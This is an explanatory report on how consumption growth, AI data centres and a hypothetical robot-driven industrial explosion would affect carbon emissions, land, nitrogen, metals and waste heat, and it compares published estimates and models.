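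However, environmental footprints are spread more equally than spending. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person accounts for everything, is 0.69 for spending, 0.58 for carbon emissions and 0.46 for the loss of wildlife. An extra dollar therefore tends to do less damage when a rich person spends it than when a poor person does. Poor people spend much of any gain on food, which drives nitrogen, land and water use. They also benefit the most from extra money. The poorest tenth stayed within all six per-person limits that the study examined.

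So far, growth in consumption has not gone mainly to people who lack the basics. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, estimated how much energy and material each country needs for its poorest tenth to live decently. About half of all countries fall short. In absolute terms, use per person has been growing four times as fast in countries with a surplus as in those with a shortfall. For example, a country that uses 200 gigajoules per person and raises that by 1% adds four times as much as one that uses 20 and raises it by 2.5%.

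The world already uses more energy than it would need to meet this standard everywhere, even if inequality within each country stayed as it is today. If machines made goods cheap everywhere, ending poverty would add fairly little pressure compared with further consumption growth among people who are already rich.

### How much growth can cleaner production offset?

If an economy grows at a yearly rate of g, intensity must fall by g/(1 + g) a year to hold pressure steady. That is 2.0% under modest growth, 4.8% under strong growth and 23% in an industrial explosion. Conversely, if intensity falls by d a year, the fastest growth it can offset is d/(1 − d).

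The table applies this to some of the longest and fastest falls on record. The rates for country groups are approximate. They are the contributions of technology and trade in the preprint, divided by the average size of the footprint.

| Pressure | Where and when | Yearly fall in intensity | Growth it can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon footprint | Britain, 2013–2019 | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Six air pollutants (territorial) | United States, 1971–2001 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
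| Land footprint | Emerging economies, 2000–2020 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Land footprint | Advanced economies, 2000–2020 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Climate footprint | Advanced economies, 2000–2020 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Nitrogen footprint | Emerging economies, 2000–2020 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Nitrogen footprint | Advanced economies, 2000–2020 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Climate footprint | Emerging economies, 2000–2020 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

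Most of these rates would roughly offset modest growth. Only Britain's rate for carbon would offset strong growth, and it covers seven years in which the country was phasing out coal. In 2018, Per Espen Stoknes and Johan Rockström proposed that growth is "genuinely" green only if GDP per tonne of CO2 rises by about 5% a year. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington report that some Nordic countries seem to meet this standard on territorial emissions, but that Tilsted and colleagues later found the result depends on how researchers count emissions.

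Intensity could fall faster than it has in the past, because growth itself can change the rate. Emerging economies grew about three times as fast as advanced ones, and their land and nitrogen intensity also fell faster, partly because farming shrinks as a share of a fast-growing economy. Their climate intensity fell more slowly than that of advanced economies, because they were building coal plants, steelworks and cities. Climate intensity would probably also fall more slowly in an economy that grew by building robots and factories, unless its power was clean from the start.

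None of the rates in the table comes close to the 23% that an industrial explosion would require. Rich countries did make cuts that fast once, when they gave up the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were destroying the ozone layer. They signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and had stopped nearly all use of newly made CFCs by 1996. A cut of 95% in nine years works out at 28% a year. But they were banning a small group of chemicals that manufacturers could replace, and farmers have no replacement for nitrogen.

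## What AI uses and saves so far

Most records of national footprints end before AI used much energy. AI now has its own footprint, mainly from data centres, the buildings full of servers that run it. People also use AI both to save energy and to find more oil.

### Electricity

Nobody measures AI's electricity use directly. Technology companies publish totals, but de Vries-Gao, in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, points out that they don't separate AI from their other computing. Analysts at the International Energy Agency (IEA), which has 32 member countries, start instead from the number of servers in use. They explain the method in the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026):

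average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

Utilisation is how hard the server works, on a scale from 0 to 1. A server that draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full load averages 6.8 kilowatts at a utilisation of 0.6. The analysts then multiply this figure by the ratio of the building's total electricity use to its computers' use, which is above 1 mainly because of cooling. At the 2025 world average ratio of 1.38, this server accounts for 82 megawatt-hours a year, about as much as eight American homes.

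The method gives 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) for all data centres in 2025, up 17% in a year. The IEA's four cases for 2030 range from 833 to 1,008 TWh, with a central case of 945. The range is narrow because shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections limit how fast anyone can build. The cases for 2035, which the IEA calls exploratory, range from 942 to 1,637 TWh. A United Nations University report of June 2026 also gives 945 TWh for 2030, but this is probably the IEA's central projection rather than independent support for it.

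Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, tried to separate AI's electricity use from that of other computing. They listed 9,946 data centres and trained a statistical model to identify AI sites from features such as liquid cooling and tightly packed servers. Their estimate leaves out AI sites with too little public information but includes all the electricity used by sites that also do other work, so it could be too low or too high.

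| | Latest estimate | Share of world | Projection | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all data centres | 485 TWh (2025) | 1.7% | 945 TWh (2030) | 2.8% |
| Electricity, AI sites only | 57 TWh (2024) | 0.2% | 250 TWh (2030) | 0.7% |
| Emissions from electricity, all data centres | About 175 Mt (2025) | 0.5% | 350 Mt (2035) | 0.9% |
| Emissions from electricity, AI sites only | 20 Mt (2024) | 0.05% | 69 Mt (2030) | 0.2% |
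| Water consumed, all data centres | 0.56 km³ (2023) | 0.05% | 1.2 km³ (2030) | 0.1% |

Mt stands for million tonnes. The 350 Mt figure comes from the report's summary, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The summary describes this as a doubling, which implies about 175 Mt today. The electricity shares use world totals of 28,600 TWh for 2025, from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026), and 33,600 TWh for 2030, an IEA forecast reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The emissions shares are relative to current fossil CO2 emissions of about 38 billion tonnes a year, and the water shares are relative to the roughly 1,200 cubic kilometres that people consume each year.

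### Emissions and the rush for power

A data centre's emissions depend heavily on where it gets its power. Xie and colleagues project that a kilowatt-hour used for AI in 2030 will cause 86 grams of emissions in Britain and 461 grams in China. In Oregon, they expect AI's electricity use to nearly double while its emissions roughly halve, because the state's grid is getting cleaner so quickly. But they expect AI's emissions to fall in only six of the 80 countries and American states they studied.

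In Texas, burning gas on site at AI data centres could cancel most of the emissions savings from a cleaner grid. If the grid stayed as it is, AI data centres there would emit about 17 Mt in 2030. The expected shift to wind and solar power would cut that to 10 Mt, but the on-site gas that developers plan to burn would bring it back up to 16 Mt. Developers choose gas largely because they can have a turbine installed within weeks, while a new transmission line can take four to eight years. In an industrial explosion, every builder would face the same pressure to use whichever power source is available first.

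The IEA is less sure that on-site gas is quicker, because turbines are scarce and a reliable supply needs generating capacity 30 to 70% above the data centre's demand. Only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building. Technology companies also signed around 40% of the world's corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. Those contracts reduce emissions only if they lead to plants that would not otherwise be built.

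*The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) reports that Google's emissions rose by 54% between 2019 and 2024 and Microsoft's by 23% between 2020 and 2024, although both companies had promised to reach net zero or better by 2030.

### Water, land and hardware

Data centres evaporate water to cool their servers, and the power stations and chip factories that supply them also use water. The table's water figures are IEA estimates that Rottenberg and colleagues cite. KTH's *AI servers could use ten percent of U.S. electricity by 2030* (2025) reports a much higher estimate from a study in *Nature Sustainability*. The study found that American AI servers alone could consume 0.73 to 1.1 cubic kilometres a year by 2030, nearly as much as the IEA expects for all the world's data centres. Even the higher estimate is a tiny part of world water use, though a cluster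 of data centres in a dry basin could still disturb its rivers.

Data centres also appear to use little land. The 9,946 in Xie and colleagues' inventory would take up less than 0.01% of the world's land even if each covered a square kilometre, which is far more than most do. This estimate excludes the mines, solar farms and gas fields that supply them.

None of the electricity figures includes the emissions from making servers. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede (2025), in *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres*, built a model that does, and that also tracks how often operators replace their hardware and how fast the grid gets cleaner. At its simplest, the calculation is

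yearly emissions = manufacturing emissions ÷ years of use + electricity use × emissions per kilowatt-hour

Suppose, for illustration, that making the server that uses 82 megawatt-hours a year, along with its share of the building, emits 20 tonnes, and that the operator keeps the server for five years. Manufacturing then adds 4 tonnes a year. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity adds 33 tonnes a year, so manufacturing accounts for 11% of the total. On a very clean grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, manufacturing accounts for about half.

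*Code, carbon, kilowatts*, a report by the insurer Allianz Trade, describes the same shift for AI as a whole. Electricity causes more than 70% of AI's emissions today, but if power generation got cleaner quickly, hardware and buildings would approach half of the total by 2030. Clean power would therefore leave much of AI's footprint in place unless chip factories and mines also changed.

*State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (Joshi, 2026) suggests that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than all international aviation. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures. International flights emit more than 500 Mt of CO2 a year, about three times what the IEA's figures imply for the electricity used by all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Manufacturing would have to account for most of the difference, but Allianz Trade puts manufacturing's share far lower. Joshi's evidence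 about new projects is more worrying. In a selection of large American projects, developers were buying 70% of their power from fossil fuels.

### Cheaper prompts, bigger totals

In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. But electricity use by Google's data centres rose 27% in 2024, to about 31 TWh, or 0.1% of the world's electricity. The two periods overlap only partly, and the data centres also run search, video and cloud services, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the growth came from AI.

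A median can also miss most of the energy use. If 1% of requests use 1,000 times as much energy as the rest, they account for 91% of the total but don't change the median. The IEA finds that generating video, or running an agent (a program that carries out a long task in many steps), can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

The IEA estimates that energy use per AI task across the industry has fallen at least tenfold a year, faster than efficiency has improved in any other energy technology. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres still grew by 50% in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, that growth would have required at least 15 times as many tasks. This looks like backfire, but companies were also spending heavily to make AI more capable, so cheaper computing explains only part of the growth.

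Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, calculates that the electricity data centres use today could generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Demand for chat should therefore level off, as demand for light did, but demand for agents may not, because nobody has to read what they produce.

### How researchers estimate the savings

AI can also cut emissions elsewhere, for example by adjusting a building's heating or a furnace's temperature. Most estimates of the total come down to one multiplication:

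saving = a sector's emissions × share of the sector that adopts AI × average cut where it does

Engineers can measure in trials how much a tool cuts emissions. The share of a sector that will adopt it is mostly a guess, but it affects the total saving just as much. In a sector that emits 1,000 Mt, a tool that cuts emissions by 10% saves 50 Mt if half the sector adopts it and 10 Mt if a tenth does.

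The IEA's 2025 wide-adoption case assumes that existing AI applications spread across industry, transport, buildings and power. It excludes future discoveries, such as better batteries. In this case, AI saves 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2035, nearly 4% of today's fossil emissions. The IEA calculated what could happen if adoption went well and did not present the result as a forecast. Allianz Trade gives a net figure of about 750 million tonnes.

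The IEA's 2026 report estimates that AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of final energy consumption, "if barriers to wider uptake are overcome". In its survey of energy companies, the biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills. For buildings, IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia put the potential savings at about 300 TWh of electricity a year, but they warn that ownership is fragmented and incentives are weak. When a landlord pays for a better control system, the tenant often gets the lower bill. The 300 TWh is less than the 460 TWh that the IEA expects data centres to add to electricity demand between 2025 and 2030.

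Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues reached a much larger total in *Green and intelligent* (2025). They estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2035 in three areas:

| Area | Yearly saving by 2035 (billion tonnes) | What AI would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | Get more usable power from wind and solar farms |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | Make alternative proteins good and cheap enough for many people to switch |
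| Cars | 0.5 to 0.6 | Speed up the move to electric and shared vehicles |

Stern, Romani and colleagues compare these savings with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of extra emissions from data centres, so by their estimate AI saves far more than it emits. But the food assumption accounts for almost the whole gap between their low and high totals. It is also the least certain of the three, since American sales of plant-based meat have been falling. If people did switch, the land and nitrogen boundaries might benefit more than the climate, because livestock and their feed use a great deal of both and few other changes would help those boundaries as much.

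Both estimates describe what AI could save by 2035 compared with a future in which it does less, so neither shows that AI is cutting the world's emissions now. If rebound cancelled half of the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes of savings, as it seems to do for energy efficiency in general, 700 million tonnes would remain before subtracting AI's own emissions.

### What the research covers

Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects, which they found with searches that ran to the end of 2024. Some 82% portrayed the effects as mainly positive and 8% as negative. The proportions change with what the researchers examined:

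| Level | Share of the studies | Share of these that are positive |
|---|---|---|
| A particular application, such as a smart power grid | 58% | 92% |
| The wider economy and people's behaviour | 11% | 53% |

Studies of the computing itself were 69% positive, often because they reported gains in efficiency.

The 92% is weak evidence about AI in general, because engineers who design a tool to save energy usually report that it does. A logistics company that uses AI to deliver more parcels has no reason to publish a paper on the extra diesel it burns. The review also gives each study's verdict equal weight, regardless of the tonnes involved, so a study of one office's heating counts as much as a study of a continent.

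Even so, about half of the economy-wide studies were positive, so they don't clearly support the pessimists either. Fewer than 60 studies were economy-wide. Coverage of the planetary boundaries is even more limited: 72% of the studies deal with energy use or CO2, under 5% deal with water, and hardly any consider land, materials or wildlife.

### Cheaper oil, gas and minerals

Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, argue that most research overlooks harmful uses of AI. Oil companies use AI to model reservoirs and run rigs remotely, and the paper cites an industry estimate that AI and other digital tools can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20%. Mining companies hope AI will make deep-sea deposits cheaper to find, and advertisers use it to sell more products.

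Nobody seems to have converted this estimate into tonnes of CO2, so the calculation here is a rough one. If production makes up a quarter of what drivers pay for fuel and oil companies pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 2.5 to 5%. People would then use 0.1 to 2% more fuel, based on the price elasticities of −0.05 to −0.40 that Gillingham and colleagues report for petrol and electricity. Oil causes about 12 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so annual emissions would rise by roughly 15 to 250 Mt. The top of that range exceeds the implied 175 Mt from all data centres' electricity today but is well below the IEA's 1,400 Mt of possible savings.

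The true figure could be lower, since large producers sometimes hold back supply to keep prices up, or higher over decades if cheap oil delayed the switch to electric cars. Cheaper mining has mixed effects, because batteries and power lines need copper and lithium, but cheaper exploration is bad for wildlife on the seabed.

### Emissions from AI-driven growth

If AI makes workers more productive, the economy produces more and uses more energy. Estimates of this effect vary enormously.

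The smallest estimate comes from *Watts and Bots*, by Anthony Harding and Juan Moreno-Cruz. They combined early estimates of which American jobs would adopt AI with each industry's energy use per dollar of output, and found an increase of 0.02% of US CO2 emissions per year. *Power Hungry* (2025), by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), simulated the growth of data centres to 2030 using a model of many linked national economies. It found that under current policies this growth would raise US emissions by up to 5.5% and global emissions by up to 1.2%. These figures are probably high, because the IMF put AI-driven electricity use in 2030 at about 1,500 TWh, 50% more than the IEA's highest case for all data centres.

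Using estimates of how much AI could speed up individual tasks, the IEA concluded that the extra economic growth would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. It also estimated that AI could save 3% of final energy use, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. But the savings depend on overcoming barriers in individual buildings and factories, while the growth requires no such effort.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, and assumed a carbon price that starts at only $6 a tonne. Without AI, growth in output per person slows to 1.8% a year by 2100. In their modest case AI holds it at about 2.1%, and in their transformative case it reaches 4.1%.

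| Estimate | Where and when | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Harding and Moreno-Cruz | United States, per year | 0.02% of CO2 emissions |
| IMF | World, 2030 | Up to 1.2% of emissions |
| IEA | World, 2035 | 1 to 4% of energy demand |
| Ye and colleagues, modest AI | World, 2100 | 23% of emissions |
| Ye and colleagues, transformative AI | World, 2100 | 80% of emissions |

Warming by 2100 is 0.1°C higher in the modest case and 0.8°C higher in the transformative case. For AI to add no emissions overall, its applications would have to cut the whole economy's carbon intensity by about 28% in the modest case and 90% in the transformative case.

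Ye and colleagues' results depend heavily on their assumption that AI equipment has a higher carbon intensity than other equipment. They use this assumption because DICE has no separate power sector. In the transformative case, computing alone adds 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2100, more than all fossil fuels emit today, and growth in the rest of the economy adds 21 billion. If data centres ran on clean power by then, most of the 40 billion tonnes would disappear, but the 21 billion from general growth is harder to dismiss.

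The outcome also depends heavily on policy. With almost no carbon price, climate damage cancels about a quarter of the economic gains from transformative AI, compared with about 1% under the model's optimal carbon tax.

### Why today's footprint is a poor guide to abundance

The IEA estimates a small growth effect because it expects AI to help mainly knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where extra output takes little extra energy. That fits AI that writes reports and code, but the same method would give a much larger effect for robots that build factories and power plants.

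If AI raised the world's growth from 2% to 5% a year, output after ten years would be a third higher than it would otherwise have been. Emissions would also be a third higher if emissions per unit of output didn't change. A third of today's fossil CO2 is almost 13 billion tonnes, about 36 times the 350 million tonnes the IEA expects from data centres in 2035. AI's savings could also be much larger than data centres' emissions. Coal emits around 16 billion tonnes a year, and if AI helped clean power replace a tenth of that coal, the saving would be more than four times what the data centres emit.

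AI's present footprint is almost no guide to its future effect on the boundaries where farming is the main pressure. Data centres use no fertiliser and very little land, so AI's effect on nitrogen, forests and wildlife will depend on what people eat when they are richer and how farmers grow it.

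## Engineering models of a fully automated economy

No fully automated economy exists yet, so nobody can measure its footprint. But researchers have used governments' detailed records of what factories use to estimate how fast factories could multiply if they needed no workers.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages: AI first directs human workers, then runs factories in which robots build more robots and factories, and eventually uses nanotechnology to build things at the molecular scale. They expect AI software to improve explosively first and physical production to follow more slowly. The paper is a rough research note for Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

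Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made much more detailed calculations for the robot factories, in the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

### How fast could factories multiply?

A hypothetical factory makes only the kinds of robots and machines that it uses itself. It owns $100 million of equipment and makes $80 million of goods a year. It uses up $20 million of those goods as parts, and another $8 million replaces equipment that has worn out. The remaining $52 million is new equipment, so the factory grows at a rate of 0.52 a year. If it puts new equipment to work immediately, it doubles in 16 months.

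A real economy has hundreds of industries that depend on one another. Binder uses the American input-output table for 2017, which is the same kind of table that researchers use for footprints. It covers 398 industries, and companion records show what equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. As before, let x be the output of each industry and A the inputs per dollar of output. Let B be the stock of equipment and buildings per dollar of yearly output, and D the yearly wear per dollar of output. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

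x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Output has to cover parts, repairs and expansion. With most mixes of industries, some product, such as steel or electricity, runs short. Only one mix balances the equation for every industry at once, and its growth rate is the fastest the economy can sustain. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. In the one-factory example, A is 0.25, D is 0.10 and B is 1.25, so g = (1 − 0.25 − 0.10) ÷ 1.25 = 0.52.

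Binder then adds the cost of replacing workers. A $30,000 humanoid robot that works around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Data centres supply its intelligence. Later steps allow for mines needing more equipment per tonne as good deposits run out, the months it takes to build and deliver things, and people consuming some of the output. The table adds these steps one at a time and gives growth rates for plants that run day and night, with and without stops for maintenance.

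| Added at this step | Rate, with stops | Doubling time | Rate, no stops | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

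These rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.59 multiplies output by 1.8 in a year. An economy that reinvested nearly all its output would double in 9 to 14 months. Including consumption lengthens the doubling time to 1.2 to 2.2 years.

The figures that include consumption still assume a lot of saving. They come from a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. Because investment returns are so high, people in the model reinvest more than half of what they produce, whereas Americans today reinvest about a fifth. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any work people can do at a competitive cost.) If growth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, an economy that reinvested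 a fifth would double about every four years, growing about 18% a year. No large economy has sustained growth that fast, but it is below the 30% that defines an industrial explosion.

The estimates don't depend much on the choice of country. In less detailed data, the rate was 0.54 for the United States and between 0.39 and 0.68 for fifteen other rich countries. Binder's essay states that a tenfold increase in the price of robots and computing would make no significant difference, but in the series it cuts the rate from 0.79 to 0.46.

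Growth also couldn't start at full speed, because today's economy makes too few machines. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again.

### Robots need metal, not food

The fastest-growing economy produces a very different mix of goods from today's. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals, such as raw steel and aluminium, from 0.6% to 6.7%. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, since prices would change as the economy did.

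An automated economy no larger than today's would make about 11 times as much metal, so its environmental pressure per unit of output would probably rise unless the metalworks became much cleaner. Growth theorists, by contrast, usually expect changes in the mix of output to help the environment. If the economy grew at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, pressure per unit of output would have to fall by 45% a year to keep total pressure constant.

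Farming is a very small part of this mix. Robots need no food, so the factories would add little to farmers' use of nitrogen and phosphorus. Pressure on the planetary boundaries for these nutrients would come from the output that people consume.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets the robots change their production methods and finds doubling times of four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from reviving American methods from as far back as 1947, which used more labour and less machinery. This makes sense once labour is nearly free, but many of those methods predate modern pollution controls. A chimney filter is equipment that adds nothing to a factory's sales, so an owner who cared only about growth would leave it out unless the law required it.

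Another part of the gain comes from cheap equipment that wears out quickly. When the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible fraction of the total stock for nearly all its life. Disposable equipment uses more material, but it makes bad choices easier to reverse. For example, a coal plant built to last 5 years locks in far less CO2 than one built to last 40.

### Why fossil fuels have a head start

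Binder compares energy sources by imagining an economy that runs entirely on each one. For the clean sources, Binder assumes that electricity replaces all direct use of fuel and that electric motors and heaters need a third as much energy as the engines and boilers they replace. The table uses projected costs for 2030 and leaves out construction delays.

| Energy source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
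|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Today's mix, if oil and gas need five times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

The clean economies grow more slowly because they need more equipment for each unit of energy, which leaves less for new factories. An economy powered by solar without storage grows almost as fast as one powered by fossil fuels, but it can't power a steelworks at night.

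If two countries of equal size automate at the same time, one using fossil fuels and the other using solar panels with batteries, the fossil-fuelled country would produce about twice as much after two years. If nobody charges for the environmental damage, competition favours fossil fuels at first.

Fuel shortages would not correct this soon. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, the scarcest fuel, and about 1,500 billion remain. Natural gas could support several more doublings, and coal is effectively unlimited at any plausible size of economy. By interpolation between Binder's figures, extracting oil and gas would have to take seven to nine times as much equipment before nuclear power or solar with batteries became the faster choice.

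Binder concludes that climate effects, rather than supply, would ultimately limit fossil fuel use. But climate damage limits burning only if governments act on it, because it doesn't physically prevent burning the way a fuel shortage does.

If fossil CO2 emissions started from today's 38 billion tonnes a year and grew at a continuous rate of 0.79 per year, they would total about 370 billion tonnes in just under three years. If half of that stayed in the air, the CO2 concentration would rise from 426 ppm to the high-risk line of 450 ppm. At the present pace, that rise would take about a decade.

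The size of the fossil advantage is uncertain. Real grids mix several sources, and wind alone reaches 0.65, excluding storage costs. The rate for solar with batteries rises from 0.37 at 2023 costs to 0.49 at projected 2035 costs, so the fossil advantage is largest if automation comes early.

### Solar panels built to last a year

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, mainly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. That durability matters little in an economy that doubles every year, so Binder also worked out a design for a panel that lasts one year.

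The panel is a plastic film slightly thinner than a sheet of paper. Robots would unroll it over the ground and pin it down with steel staples. Inside are two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron, and release it by letting the iron rust again. The energy payback time is

energy needed to build the system ÷ energy it delivers per day

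With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line, this comes to about 10 days. Once the estimate includes the factories that make the parts and the time to build them, the power supply could double about every 16 days. With factories like today's, doubling would take about a month.

Ten-day panels could make solar power better for growth than fossil fuels. In the faster version of the model that Binder uses for this comparison, an economy that runs on fossil fuels grows at a rate of 1.15 a year, and one that runs on today's type of solar panel grows at 0.48. If energy took no effort to supply, the rate would be about 1.5. An economy with ten-day panels might grow almost that fast, in which case even an owner who cared only about growth would choose solar power over coal.

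But nobody has built such a system, and a key material in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Builders would start with technology that already works, so fossil fuels could be the main energy source for the first few doublings, until solar power overtook them. The CO2 from those doublings would stay in the air.

The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. The panels would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site, so covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 TW, or 6 petawatts (PW). The table shows what systems of three sizes would need, with metals and other elements in millions of tonnes.

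| | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's land | 1.7% | 17% | 100% | |
| Iron | 2,750 | 27,500 | 164,000 | 87,000 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,270 | 980 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,550 | 140 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most |

Iodine and caesium would run short first, before the system reaches 100 TW. Seawater contains far more iodine, but extracting it costs more, and other panel designs could probably do without caesium. Demand for nickel would exceed known reserves at about 540 TW, and demand for copper at about 1,100 TW. Reserves include only what miners can extract profitably today, so cheap robots would enlarge them, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Metals therefore seem unlikely to stop the first few doublings, though mining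 them would still destroy habitat.

Land is harder to replace. At 100 TW, five times today's energy use, solar panels would cover 2.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Algeria. Deserts have room for that, since the Sahara alone could supply about 370 TW. At 1,000 TW, the panels would cover an area the size of North America, and it would be very difficult to avoid farmland, forest and other habitat.

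The panels are short-lived, and replacing all of them once a year at 100 TW would take about 170 million tonnes of plastic film, more than a third of the plastic the world makes now. The light-absorbing layers also contain lead. Unless the robots collected and recycled nearly all of this material, the design would ease pressure on the climate but add to pressure from novel entities.

### Waste heat

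Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a motor or a computer. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put energy use at 633 exajoules a year, which is the 20 TW already mentioned. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres, that is

20 trillion watts ÷ 510 trillion m² = 0.04 W/m²

Waste heat is a trivial cause of warming today compared with greenhouse gases and other pollutants, which already add 3.1 W/m². But using about 500 TW from fossil fuels, nuclear fission or nuclear fusion would release enough heat to add 1 W/m², the planetary boundary for radiative forcing, even if no CO2 reached the air. That is about 25 times today's energy use. If energy use grew in line with output, it would reach that level in about 160 years at 2% annual growth, 65 years at 5% and 12 years at 30%.

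An extra 1 W/m² would eventually warm the planet by roughly 0.8°C, on the usual estimates of how strongly the climate responds. Unlike the warming from CO2, waste heat stops as soon as people switch off the machines.

Nachtrieb and Smith show that the time to reach any fixed limit is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate. They argue that AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3% to 15% a year, which would cut the time to reach each limit to about a fifth. Their projection extends the recent growth of data centres for decades, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

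Solar power differs because the sunlight would have reached the Earth anyway. If no panel were there, the ground would absorb most of it and turn it into heat. Panels turn some of the light into electricity first, and that electricity becomes heat wherever people use it. The planet gains heat only if the panel reflects less light than the ground beneath it did. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) includes this effect in its equation for the Earth's heat balance. For each square metre of panel,

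extra heat = sunlight × (reflectivity of the ground − reflectivity of the panel)

Suppose sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre and a solar panel reflects 10% of it, or 20 watts. Grassland that reflects 20% would have reflected 40 watts, so replacing it with the panel means the planet absorbs an extra 20 watts. On bright sand that reflects 35%, the extra is 50 watts. The panel delivers 40 watts of electricity in both places. By comparison, a typical coal plant releases about two units of heat for every unit of electricity, and the electricity itself eventually becomes a third unit of heat. Nuclear plants are similar.

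| Source of electricity | Heat added per unit of electricity | Electricity supply that adds 1 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Coal or nuclear | 3 | 170 TW |
| Solar panels on bright sand | 1.25 | 410 TW |
| Solar panels on grassland | 0.5 | 1,000 TW |

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar power thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that was already arriving. That is close to true on dark ground but not on bright sand. Building in deserts spares forests and farms, but deserts are often where panels add the most heat. Solar power still allows one to three more doublings than coal or nuclear power before waste heat alone reaches the limit. Making other surfaces more reflective could offset some of the heat.

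### Growth models with waste heat

*Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) adds waste heat to a standard growth model. Technology improves by 1.9% a year, production gives off heat, and higher temperatures reduce output and technical progress. The result depends on how fast people reduce the heat released per unit of output. The table shows the loss of output per person compared with an economy without heat damage.

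| Yearly fall in heat per unit of output | 2100 | 2200 | 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.4% (recent trend) | 0.7% | 19% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 3% | 19% |

If heat per unit of output falls faster than technology improves, the planet doesn't warm. Otherwise, economic growth eventually slows to the rate at which heat per unit of output falls.

The dates in Curtis and Lugauer's simulation look far too early. In the simulation, waste heat alone warms the planet by 1 to 2°C by 2100. But if energy use grows by 1.5% a year, the rate behind their central case, waste heat in 2100 would be about 0.13 W/m², enough for roughly 0.1°C of warming. The serious losses would probably come two centuries or more later than the simulation shows. The long-run result doesn't depend on the dates, though, and an industrial explosion would make the losses come sooner.

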